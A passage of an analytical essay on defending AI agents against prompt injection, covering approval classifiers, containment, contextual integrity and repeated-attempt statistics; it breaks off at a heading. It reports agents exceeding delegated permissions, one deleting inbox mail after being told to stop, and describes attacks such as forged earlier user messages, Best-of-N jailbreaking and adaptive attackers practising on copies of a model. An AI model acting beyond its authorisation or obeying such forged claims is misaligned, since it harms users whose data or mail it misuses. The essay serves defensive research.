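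Anthropic responded to fatigue by having software answer most of the prompts. Auto mode, which combines probes and a classifier and performed very well in the browser test, became the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. Its classifier, a language model, receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the tool results, which might contain an attacker's text, and the agent's explanations, which might be persuasive but wrong.

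The classifier works in two stages. A fast check errs towards blocking and flags 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower check then reasons about the flagged actions and reduces false alarms to 0.4%. In Anthropic's first published tests, the two stages together missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In these misses, the classifier had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system hands the decision back to a person.

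In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed (about 5%), compared with 13.6% of all the dangerous commands, so the two checks partly failed on the same cases. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 commands, hardly more than auto mode alone.

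This is strong evidence against relying on tired people, although it comes from the company that sells the alternative. It is weaker evidence against relying on careful people, and Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Automated approval also relies on a language model's judgement, which containment was supposed to make less important. If a classifier misses one dangerous command in ten, a spending cap or a sandbox is still needed to limit the damage.

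### The cost in usefulness

The main objection is that an agent with few permissions can't do much. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. Another objection is that better models will make the limits unnecessary. OpenAI expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist deception better than a person would, but says such a model won't be feasible or affordable for every application.

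People who favour containment reply that the right limits don't interfere with most of the work. A customer service worker with a refund cap can still settle ordinary complaints and pass the large ones to a manager. Zhong and colleagues offer some evidence for this. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded 99% of the time, the same rate as without it, and interrupted the user less often. The agent didn't have to ask permission for each change because the user could undo it, so containment can give an agent more freedom.

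The case for limiting damage is strongest where a company can cap or reverse the harm. If an email assistant sends staff records to an outsider, the harm is serious and can't be reversed, so the company has to restrict the assistant's ability to send mail or make it ask the employee first. Asking protects the records only if the employee reads the confirmation request.

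## The view that the problem is judgement about context, not separating commands from data

A refund cap limits what a dishonest customer can take, but the agent still has to decide which refunds to pay below the cap, based on what customers tell it. Plenty of ordinary work also requires an agent to act on text that its user didn't write. *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay the latest electricity bill. The agent has to take the amount and the account number from the bill.

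Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, conclude from such cases that separating commands from data is the wrong goal. A defence that ignores every instruction from a third party stops the agent from doing its job. A defence that lets some through has to judge which ones are proper, and the wording alone is often not enough to tell. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, illustrate this with a document containing an instruction to send the finished report to a certain address. That instruction is just text to summarise if the user asked for a summary, but it is a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions.

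### Tasks that need other people's instructions

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, tested what happens to defences when third-party instructions are useful. By their count, only six of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way, so a defence can do well there by sticking to the first plan. They wrote 60 tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life, each of which depends on at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that tells the visitor to log in first. With GPT-4o as the agent, the results were:

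| Defence | User tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate (share of security cases) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 60.0% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Protect AI | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The defences in this table that stopped most attacks also kept the agent from completing most of its tasks. CaMeL writes its program before it reads anything, so it completed no tasks. DRIFT, which starts from a plan but has a checker that can approve departures from it, completed 30% of tasks, with an attack success rate of 0.8%.

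These numbers probably overstate the problem. Agents kept stopping to ask the user for confirmation, so Li and colleagues told them to finish every task without asking, and no defence could pass a doubtful step to a person.

One result also goes against the argument. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, completed 10% of the tasks, and attacks on it succeeded 11.9% of the time. After training with the improved SecAlign method, it completed 55%, and attacks succeeded 9.0% of the time. A model trained to ignore commands in data could apparently still use the helpful ones, at least when the attacks came from a fixed template.

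### Contextual integrity

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian take their alternative from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. The theory judges a flow of information by whether it fits the norms of its setting. A patient may properly share a diagnosis with a doctor, but the doctor shouldn't pass it on to the patient's employer. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) lists the five parameters of such a norm: the sender, the receiver, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information may pass, such as consent, authorisation or notice.

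Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same parameters to an agent's actions, and treat the true origin of a request as part of the sender parameter. Suppose the employee with the email assistant has told it to handle the accountant's payroll requests. Such a request and the restructuring email then compare as follows:

| Parameter | Payroll request | Restructuring email |
|---|---|---|
| Sender of the request | The accountant | A stranger |
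| Receiver of the data | The accountant | An outside address |
| Subject | The staff | The staff |
| Information type | Payroll records | Staff records |
| Transmission principle | The employee's authorisation | An authorisation the employee never gave |

The subject is the same and the information is similar. The restructuring email is an attack because of who asks for the records, who receives them and the lack of authorisation. The stranger also lies about being authorised.

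On this account, most injections give a false value for a parameter that would make the action proper if it were true. Text that imitates a system message falsifies the sender. In a travel-booking example, an outside agent falsifies the information type by describing a non-refundable deposit as a free hold, or falsifies the receiver by routing the deposit through a company it hasn't mentioned. An attacker can also leave all five parameters unchanged and argue for the wrong conclusion, for instance by claiming that an important client will leave unless the assistant confirms a meeting now.

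The theory helps sort attacks but doesn't supply the norms. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* accepts that if no norm covers an information flow, there may be no answer to whether the flow is appropriate. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a dispute over whether the theory needs revising for agents, which can work in many contexts at once and turn one instruction into actions across several services. The relevant norms may be hard to identify in advance.

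### Two situations that look the same

The formal part of the argument concerns cases where the agent can't know enough. Suppose a message asking for the staff records arrives from the accountant's real account. In situation w⁺, the accountant wrote it, while in situation w⁻, a stranger broke into the mailbox and wrote the same words. The agent should send the records in w⁺ but not in w⁻.

Write O(w) for everything the agent has when it decides, including the conversation, its memory and the result of every check it was able to run. A policy π gives the probability that the agent sends the records after observing o. By assumption the two situations produce the same observation:

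O(w⁺) = O(w⁻) = o

The policy depends only on o, so the agent sends the records with the same probability, p = π(o), in both situations. Its two possible errors are then:

- wrongful action, which is sending the records in w⁻, with probability p
- wrongful refusal, which is withholding them in w⁺, with probability 1 − p

The two probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more. A model that sends the records to the thief only 10% of the time will refuse the real accountant 90% of the time. A fixed rule has p equal to 0 or 1, so it always makes one error and never the other.

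Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that their theorem is conditional. It does not show that such pairs exist in every deployment or estimate how common they are. The "always" in their title follows only if at least one such pair remains whatever checks the agent has. They defend this premise informally, arguing that an attacker can invent endless contexts while each check covers only some of them. That is plausible for an assistant that reads mail from anyone, but much less obvious for an agent with a few tools and a reliable record of every order it handles.

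The theorem also leaves out the cost of each error. Suppose one such message in 100 is an attack, a wrongful refusal costs one unit, and a wrongful action costs H units. Always sending then costs 0.01 × H per message on average, and always refusing costs 0.99. The assistant could also ask the employee. With the best approval prompt that Hossain and colleagues tested, people approved 24.2% of unsafe requests and refused 14.2% of harmless ones. At those rates, and ignoring the employee's time, asking costs 0.01 × 0.242 × H + 0.99 × 0.142:

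| Harm from a wrongful action (H) | Always send | Always refuse | Ask the employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (a meeting confirmed by mistake) | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| 100 (a payment to the wrong person) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 (leaked staff records) | 10.00 | 0.99 | 2.56 |

The values of H and the one-in-100 rate are invented, but they show that an unavoidable trade-off can still involve little loss. For trivial actions, the assistant may as well go ahead. Asking a person works best for actions in the middle of the range. For the most harmful actions, a flat refusal is better than asking a person who approves a quarter of the attacks.

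The proof applies equally to a language model, a rule engine or a human secretary, so it gives no reason to prefer a model's judgement to a rule. If two situations look the same, even better judgement can't tell them apart without more information. The case for improving judgement therefore depends on the experiments, where the agents often had the information they needed and misused it.

### Emails that differ in one clause

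In the first experiment, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had a language model write pairs of nearly identical, realistic business emails. In the attack version, one clause claims that the assistant already has permission to reply, although the user asked only for something like a summary. The harmless version replaces that clause with a neutral invitation to reply, and the user has asked the assistant to handle such messages. The assistant should send nothing in the first case and reply in the second.

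Both emails in a pair mention an assistant, and they differ in length by at most 15 words. The instructions for writing them ruled out commands to the assistant, encoded text and any mention of prompts. A filter therefore can't succeed by spotting suspicious words.

Meta's Prompt Guard classifiers scored between 0.43 and 0.59 on AUROC, where guessing gives 0.5. This is the same ranking score that Kale and Vishwanath used for probes. The poor result is predictable because the classifiers look for commands. The attacks only make a claim, while the harmless emails invite a reply from the assistant, which is if anything closer to a command. A classifier that reads only the email also misses the user's request, which differs between the two versions.

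More surprisingly, the 70-billion-parameter SecAlign model was more likely than its base model to send emails it should not have sent. SecAlign teaches a model to ignore a second task pasted into the data. These emails contain no second task, which explains why the training wouldn't help, but it is less clear why it would hurt. In AgentDyn, the same training slightly lowered the attack success rate, but those attacks were explicit commands, which are much closer to what SecAlign trains against. Together, the two studies suggest that a model can learn to resist planted commands without learning to doubt planted claims.

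### An attacker who revises the email

The paired emails were a static test, and attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded only 0.67% of the time. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then used a second copy of Sonnet 4.6 to write the emails. They gave it the assistant's system message and, after each failed email, a judge model's verdict on whether the assistant had treated the claimed permission as the user's own or as a stranger's. The second copy had three independent runs of up to 15 emails for each of 150 scenarios.

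The attacker got the assistant to send an unauthorised email in 145 scenarios (96.7%). The attacker's first email was enough in 61.4% of cases. The most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it in the thread. The assistant identified the claim of permission in an unrevised email as an injection attempt, but after the revisions it treated the forged message in its reasoning as something the user had explicitly said.

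The best of these emails also worked on other companies' models without any changes:

| Target model | Unrevised emails | Emails revised against Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.0% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.7% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 49.7% | 92.6% |

The system message favoured the attacker by telling the assistant to act autonomously and not to ask the user whether to send, which removed the most obvious way to settle a doubtful claim. The 96.7% also includes scenarios with up to 45 attempts each. Many of the unauthorised emails were routine acknowledgements, and the assistant might have been more resistant to a request for staff records. In one run, it refused to confirm a formal audit record because the forged permission covered only routine matters. It confirmed the record after the attacker changed the forgery to cover it.

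These failures are also not examples of the theorem. In every scenario the user had asked for something that didn't involve sending mail. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec*, quoted text has no authority by default, and an assistant that applied this strictly would have sent none of the replies that relied on a forged quotation. It would occasionally have missed a genuine delegation that the user had mentioned in an old thread. The experiment shows that Sonnet 4.6 judged badly when it had orders to act alone, but not that a better judge would have failed too. Newer models have since replaced all four of those tested.

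Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tried attacks meant to use persuasion alone, without invented permission. These rarely worked on Sonnet 4.6 but succeeded 79.0% of the time against GPT-5.2, even though its system message told it to check with the user when unsure. They treat that figure as exploratory because the attacking model kept breaking the rule against inventing permission. In one run, the assistant came close to sending a reply but became more cautious when the attacker made up a standing arrangement.

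False claims don't always work elsewhere either. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) reports that Thornton (2026) planted comments in code saying that someone had already audited it, and that these did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models.

### Mistakes without an attacker

An agent can misjudge its permissions even when nobody is lying to it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 300 conversations in which a user casually lets the agent handle one kind of request from a colleague. In one, a finance director tells the agent to pull standard reports whenever Olivia asks. Later Olivia asks the agent to approve an expense. The agent should check with the director first, and any tool call counts as a failure. The unauthorised request comes either straight after the delegation or after the agent has handled between one and ten permitted requests from the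 same colleague.

A separate test used 100 email threads, each containing two requests. In one thread, a paralegal asks a lawyer's assistant to update the status of a case, which the lawyer has allowed. The paralegal also asks the assistant, in the same message, to tell an outside law firm that a contract clause is acceptable, which the lawyer hasn't approved. Half the runs included a sentence from the user saying that outside communication needs their approval.

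| Model | Acted beyond its permission, no history | The same, with history | Sent the unapproved outside email, no stated limit | The same, with stated limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% | 6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% | 34% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% | not given | not given |
| GPT-5.2 | not tested | not tested | 65% | 12% |

Seeing earlier requests helped all three models that were given them, Sonnet 4.6 most of all. The models still carried out more than 90% of permitted requests, so they hadn't simply become reluctant to act. A series of ordinary requests apparently shows the agent what the user meant. But an attacker who can shape the early requests could exploit this by teaching the agent that it may do more than the user allows.

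Some of the failures in the history test are debatable. In one conversation the user says the agent can "make or update tasks" for a colleague, but the agent fails if it raises a task's priority without checking first. Many human assistants would call the new priority an update. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that reasonable people disagree about such norms, and the theorem takes the right norm as given.

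In the mixed-request test, GPT-5.2 treated permission for one request as covering the other in about two thirds of the threads. One plain sentence from the user stopped two of the models from sending any of these unauthorised emails. A developer could also build that limit into the mail tool as a rule, which would hold for GPT-5.2 as well. Here the models lacked an explicit instruction, which users often won't think to give.

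### Ways to tell the two situations apart

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian agree that extra checks, such as verifying the sender's identity cryptographically, consulting outside records or asking the user, can tell a pair of situations apart. Once a check gives different results in the two situations, the theorem no longer applies to them.

Many of the forged messages in the iterative attack would fail a simple check like this. An assistant with access to the user's sent mail could search for the quoted message and treat it as unverified if it wasn't there. This would require one more tool call and cause some false alarms when the user had deleted the message or sent it from another account.

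Proof of identity shows which account sent a message, but it doesn't help when a stranger controls an accountant's mailbox or when the accountant is the thief. Chang and colleagues make the same point about insiders and wrongly labelled sources, and add that a source's label can change over time. If an agent saves a malicious rule from an untrusted document in its long-term memory, it may treat the rule as trusted guidance in a later session. They include a reported attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot's memory among the cases that need controls on what an agent may store.

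Weng and colleagues' system, ARGUS, checks claims against records. It keeps a graph of everything the agent has read and what led the agent to each item. When new text arrives, a language model marks passages that conflict with the task or lack support from earlier evidence. For instance, a bill's demand for an extra payment "per compliance policy" can't justify a payment unless the agent has already retrieved such a policy from an authoritative source. Before any action that changes something, ARGUS traces each value in the tool call back to the passages behind it. If one of them is suspect, it checks whether the sound passages alone support the action. It also checks every such action against the limits of the user's original request.

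The tests used GPT-4o-mini as the agent and 320 attacks written to fit tasks that depend on context. ARGUS cut the attack success rate from 28.8% to 3.8%, while the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 92.5% to 87.5%. MELON cut the attack success rate to 1.6% but completed only 65% of the tasks. So records can separate many legitimate instructions from false ones with a modest drop in completed tasks.

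When people who knew the whole design rewrote the attacks, the attack success rate against ARGUS rose only to 5.9%. But they had one final version per case, whereas the attacker in the email experiment could send 45. ARGUS also uses language models to judge the evidence, and a persuasive passage can still mislead them. And it can only check claims that leave a trace somewhere the agent can look, so the agent would block a genuine request that relied on an informal agreement over lunch.

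The user often knows things that no record contains, such as whether they approved the accountant's request. But software has to stop the agent from acting until it has asked them, because the agent may ignore an instruction to ask. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. The studies of approval prompts also found that users often approve actions they should refuse, and that many turn the prompts off.

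Even an attentive employee may not spot the fraudulent request from the hijacked mailbox. It comes from the right account and asks for something the accountant often needs, so the employee has no more reason to be suspicious than the assistant does. The employee could check by ringing the accountant on a number they already have. That would take a few minutes, which is reasonable before sending out the whole staff's records but not before answering every email.

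## Whether repeated attempts defeat any gate that sometimes fails

An employee who rings the accountant will expose one fraudulent request, but the stranger who sent it can send another next week, when the employee may be too busy to ring. Each email costs almost nothing, and the stranger needs to succeed only once. A gate that stops 95% of attacks may therefore give little protection against someone who tries 100 times.

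### What independent attempts would do

Write p for the probability that one attempt succeeds, and suppose it stays the same however many attempts have already failed. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability of at least one success is:

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Unless the chance p that a single attempt succeeds is zero, the chance P(k) that at least one of k attempts succeeds approaches 1 as k grows. The attacker needs 1/p attempts on average, so halving p only doubles that number.

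Published results don't fit this formula well. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, lists how five models did on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, an older set of competition attacks. Here are the measured success rates next to what the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts, predicted | 10 attempts, measured | 100 attempts, predicted | 100 attempts, measured |
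|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 38.2% | 33.6% | 99.2% | 63.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 53.1% | 41.9% | 99.9% | 72.4% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 58.0% | 51.1% | over 99.9% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 73.7% | 60.7% | over 99.9% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 74.0% | 58.2% | over 99.9% | 87.8% |

Every measured attack success rate is below the prediction. After 100 attempts against Opus 4.5, 37% of attackers were still failing, compared with a predicted figure of less than 1%.

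The Opus 4.5 figures are often mislabelled. Narisetty and colleagues attribute them to an adaptive attacker in coding environments, but Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 reports 10.0% after 200 attempts for that test. The figures probably come from a chart in that card that combines indirect injection with direct injection and jailbreaks. For indirect injection alone, the system card for the next model, Opus 4.6, reports 16.5% for Opus 4.5 after 100 attempts, using corrected grading.

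### Some scenarios are much harder than others

The formula goes wrong here because it treats an average as if it applied to every scenario. If there are n scenarios and an attempt at scenario i succeeds with probability pᵢ, the average success rate after k attempts is:

P̄(k) = 1 − (1/n) · Σ (1 − pᵢ)^k

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, write this as an integral, where f(p) describes how common each level of difficulty is:

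P̄(k) = 1 − ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp

Suppose p is 7.5% in 63% of the scenarios and zero in the others. The average success rate is then 4.7% for one attempt, 34.1% for ten and 63.0% for 100, which is almost exactly what Gray Swan measured for Opus 4.5. Extra attempts add nothing in scenarios where the attacker has already succeeded or, in this example, where p is zero. For the same average p, the success rate over several attempts is always lower when p varies between scenarios than when it is the same in all of them.

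Other mixtures fit equally well, though. If p were one in 10,000 in the hard scenarios instead of zero, the success rate after 100 attempts would be 63.3%, a difference too small to detect. After 10,000 attempts it would be 86%. So the Opus 4.5 results refute the prediction of near-certain success within 100 attempts, but they can't show whether attacks in the remaining scenarios would always fail or would succeed with more attempts.

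Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 allows a more direct check, because it reports the same browser attacks both by attempt and by scenario. The attacker had ten attempts at each of 389 scenarios. Against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, 6.40% of attempts succeeded. If the scenarios had been equally difficult, at least one attempt would have worked in about 48% of them. At least one worked in only 18.77%, and in those scenarios roughly a third of the attempts worked. A developer who finds scenarios where attacks often work can restrict the agent in them, which may do more good than a small improvement everywhere.

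### Best-of-N and the long tail

Researchers had already seen the same slow rise in jailbreaks. In Best-of-N sampling, software randomly changes a harmful text, image or audio request and sends version after version until the model answers one. The attacker doesn't need to know how the model works. Hughes and colleagues, in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), found no significant relationship between the changes that worked and the content of the request. The models couldn't distinguish successful versions from failures. The attack apparently worked because of the number of tries rather than any insight into the model.

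Hughes and colleagues fitted the average success rate to a power law, with constants a and b that depend on the model and the type of input:

−log P̄(k) ≈ a · k^(−b)

When P̄(k) is close to 1, the left side is roughly the share of requests the model still refuses. Under this law, multiplying the number of attempts by ten always divides the left side by 10^b. For a single request with a fixed p, the left side would shrink exponentially, which is far faster.

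Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed the data for 159 harmful requests and found that both descriptions were right. Success on each request rose as the formula for independent attempts predicts, but a small group of very resistant requests slowed the average to a power law. The exception was Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model. Every request eventually worked on it, so it had no resistant group and its average rose faster than any power law.

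A power law would mean that the average eventually reaches 100%, but later work gives less reason to expect that. *Depth, Not Breadth* is one example. The researchers behind *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) started from a model in which p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. With B for the standard beta function, the average becomes:

P̄(k) = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

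This also approaches 1. But a large share of the harmful behaviours tested never succeeded in 100 attempts, so the fit needed a separate group with p = 0. Even then it was poor, because some of the other behaviours succeeded on almost every attempt and many succeeded only rarely. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that success doesn't follow a clean power law. It also suggests that a speed-up other researchers reported at very large k could come from the limited size of their datasets. A developer therefore can't safely extend a curve measured over 100 attempts to 10,000.

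Agents show the same effect even when the attacker changes nothing between attempts. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which reports tests of a Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent. The five malicious tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. Trying each attack 25 times instead of once raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. A model can respond differently to the same text on different runs, so a single refusal was weak evidence that it would refuse the next time. If each attempt had a 57% chance of success on every task, 25 attempts would almost always have succeeded, so some tasks must have been much harder than others.

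### An attacker who learns from refusals

The assumption that attempts are independent poorly describes a person who reads each refusal and changes the next email. As the person learns, p rises from one attempt to the next, which raises the success rate, while differences between scenarios lower it.

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, built a benchmark to measure this. Each of its 21 scenarios gives an agent a job, such as drafting support replies or deciding whether a conference should accept a paper, and lets the attacker write part of the input. The attacker is a language model that receives the agent's reply and a checker's feedback after each round. The agent starts a fresh session every time, which makes it a memoryless gate: it judges each attempt with no record of earlier ones. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro played both roles in 945 contests, each of which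 ended at the first success or after 15 rounds. The share of contests the attacker won was:

| Rounds allowed | Against Opus 4.6 | Against GPT-5.4 | Against Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

Jain and colleagues reported slightly higher 15-round rates, from 8.3% to 19.0%, in an earlier abstract presented at an ICML 2026 workshop. In both versions, scoring only the first round would have made the agents look almost perfectly secure.

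Across all three agents, the attackers won three of 945 contests in the first round. At that rate, independent attempts would have won 4.7% of contests by round 15, but the attackers won 11.4%. Differences in difficulty between contests could only lower the 4.7%, so the excess suggests that the attackers learned from earlier rounds. But the first-round rate is based on only three wins, and a true rate of 0.8% would explain the whole rise without any learning.

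A separate experiment gives better evidence on this point. On three scenarios, attackers who had 15 attempts and could read their earlier attempts and the agent's replies won 13 of 36 contests. Attackers who also had 15 attempts but could not read that history won none. In two of the 13 wins, the agent had approved code that the attacker had already repaired, but 11 wins against none is still a large difference. The agents in this benchmark had no tools, so a win means only that the agent wrote something forbidden, such as a support reply containing the attacker's referral code.

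The gains from learning between attempts can also shrink. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested the models with TAP, an automated method that tries variations of promising jailbreaks and drops the others. More than half of the successes against Fable 5 (247 of 477) came at the first step, and there were far fewer new ones by the third. If the easiest successes come first, an attacker who can make only a few attempts still gets most of the benefit.

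### Opus 4.6 in code and on a screen

Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 also reports tests with Shade, Gray Swan's adaptive attacker, which could refine its attack up to 200 times for each goal. With extended thinking on, the results were:

| Setting | 1 attempt | Within 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, no safeguards | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Graphical interface, with safeguards | 9.7% | 57.1% |

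The 0% and 78.6% results came from different attackers, although VentureBeat presents them as the same attack moved from a coding environment to a graphical interface, with the narrower setting proving safer. Gray Swan had supplied a stronger attacker for the graphical tests because the old one no longer succeeded. The old attacker had a 0% success rate against Opus 4.6 with extended thinking in the graphical interface too, even after 200 attempts. The gap therefore reflects the attacker's strength as well as the setting. The coding result also didn't hold up as a general sign of safety, since a later, stronger version of Shade succeeded against the newer Opus 5 in all 40 coding scenarios.

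The safeguards, mainly classifiers that warn the model about suspected injections, nearly halved the single-attempt rate. If that had been their only effect, 200 attempts would have overcome them on every goal. The published 200-attempt rates for the graphical tests are all multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests there were 14 goals. On that reading, 200 attempts failed on three goals without the safeguards and on six with them. For a persistent attacker, those three extra failures matter more than the lower average, though three is a small number to rely on. Anthropic adds that the test favours the attacker, because the scenarios are simple and the agent can always find the injection, so real rates would probably be lower.

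### Gates that remember

The attacker in the *Adaptive Adversaries* contests remembered everything and the agent remembered nothing. Jain and colleagues also tried agents that kept the earlier rounds in their context. They varied the attacker's instructions too, telling it either that the agent would forget each attempt or that it would remember. The success rates over 54 contests each were:

| Attacker's instructions | Agent forgets | Agent remembers |
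|---|---|---|
| Written for an agent that forgets | 57.4% | 31.5% |
| Written for an agent that remembers | 3.7% | 14.8% |

Memory nearly halved the success rate of the stronger attack. Almost all of the drop came from one of the three scenarios, in which the agent extracts tasks from meeting notes and the attacker's wins fell from 13 of 18 to one. Wins fell only from 13 to 11 in a scenario about a leaked password, and stayed at five in one with forged review scores. In the bottom row, memory seems to have helped the attacker, whose wins rose from two to eight, but these numbers are small. A model that remembers earlier attempts also has the attacker's earlier arguments in its context, and the attacker can build on them.

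Ordinary code can avoid this by storing only a number. It can count refusals and, when there are too many, stop the agent or call a person, as Claude Code's auto mode does. It can also lower the agent's trust level for the rest of a session after a suspicious message, so that the agent may still read mail but not send it. Biba's rule does much the same after any untrusted message. A rate limit caps attempts per hour or day, and a ban cuts off the sender.

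These measures reduce k without changing p. When k × p is small, P(k) is roughly k × p, so halving the number of attempts lowers P(k) about as much as halving the chance that each succeeds. If p is 0.2%, an attacker needs 500 attempts on average, which takes 50 days at a limit of ten a day. The rate limit only delays the attacker, but the delay leaves time for someone to notice. With a ban after three attempts, the attacker's total chance of success is about 0.6%.

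A gate can count only the attempts it detects, and its count will also include false alarms. If a filter raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless messages, a ban after three alarms would lock out about 32% of innocent people who send 200 messages. Requiring three alarms in a row would almost never lock them out if false alarms were independent, but an attacker could avoid the ban by mixing harmless messages with the attacks.

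### New accounts and deliberate lockouts

A banned attacker can open another account. With p at 0.2% and a ban after three attempts, the attacker would need about 167 accounts on average to succeed once. That is a serious obstacle if each account requires a payment or an employer's approval. Free email addresses are easier to get, and software could create them. Each new address also starts with a clean record, so a gate that tracks each sender separately is effectively memoryless against this attacker.

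*What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public challenge to make an email agent running on Opus 4.6 reveal a secret file. In three days the agent received 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders. One person sent 20 variations in four minutes, which a rate limit would have caught. But senders averaged 2.5 emails each, so a ban after three failures would have missed many of them.

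The agent kept one memory for all senders, and around the 500th email it noted there that the volume suggested a "coordinated security exercise". It also began to skip emails that it considered probable injections, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. In a real inbox, some of the skipped emails might have come from customers.

Nobody extracted the secret, and by June there had been 6,000 attempts, according to Willison (2026). If the attempts had been independent and had the same p, zero successes would put p below about 0.05% with 95% confidence. That assumption fails because the agent knew it was under attack and most senders tried only once. Irarrázaval thinks a patient attacker who exchanged 20 emails with the agent would be more dangerous than someone who sent 20 variations at once. Willison was impressed by the result but still advises against using such an agent where an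 injection could do irreversible damage.

During the challenge, Google's fraud detection locked Irarrázaval's account in response to the flood of incoming mail and the agent's rapid requests, and it took three days to restore access. The strangers hadn't intended this, but an attacker could cause a lockout deliberately. Someone who wanted to cut the email assistant off from the accountant could send a few crude attacks with the accountant's address forged as the sender. The assistant would correctly refuse them, and those refusals would cause the gate to ban the accountant.

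Developers can reduce this danger by counting only messages whose sender they have verified, and by narrowing the penalty. After a run of refusals, for example, the assistant could keep summarising mail but need the employee's approval before sending any. An attacker who triggered the penalty would then cause a nuisance instead of a complete shutdown.

### One page and many readers

Limits on attempts work best against a user who attacks through an account with the developer. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on LessWrong, says that Anthropic will probably notice a user who keeps trying, but that outside attackers have a solid chance of eventually succeeding if a user lets them try without limit.

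An attacker who plants a command on a web page may learn nothing when an agent refuses it, because the refusal appears only on the reader's screen or nowhere at all. Attackers without feedback won none of their 36 contests, which suggests that this is a real handicap. But attackers can get feedback by renting the same model and practising on their own copy of the agent, where their failures would not appear in a victim's logs. When Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful attacks, 67.2% of the trials against the original model succeeded, compared with 11.8% against the other models.

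Attackers can also benefit from practising on a model other than their target, if that model is hard to fool. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded against every model at least once. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round.

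A planted page also replaces many attempts at one agent with one attempt at many agents. The expected number of successes is n × p, where n is the number of agents that read the page. Schneier quotes a single-attempt rate of 0.2% for Opus 5. If 100,000 such agents read the page, the expected number is:

100,000 × 0.002 = 200

The average of 200 victims holds whether or not the agents fail independently. If they did, the attacker would almost certainly get close to 200. If they all reacted identically, there would be a 99.8% chance of no victims and a 0.2% chance of 100,000. Both extremes are unrealistic. The 0.2% is also an average over many attacks and scenarios, and an attacker who has practised will publish the page that worked best, so the number of victims could be far above 200.

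A limit on attempts per agent can't help here, because each agent reads the page only once, but a record of refusals across all the provider's customers could. After the first 1,000 readers, the provider would expect two successes and 998 refusals of the same text. If it then blocked the page for everyone, the expected total would be two victims instead of 200. This works only if the agents report what they refuse and the attacker doesn't give each visitor a different version. Blocking the page also creates another lockout risk, since anyone could get a competitor's page blocked by posting an injection in its comments.

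### Which gates repetition hurts

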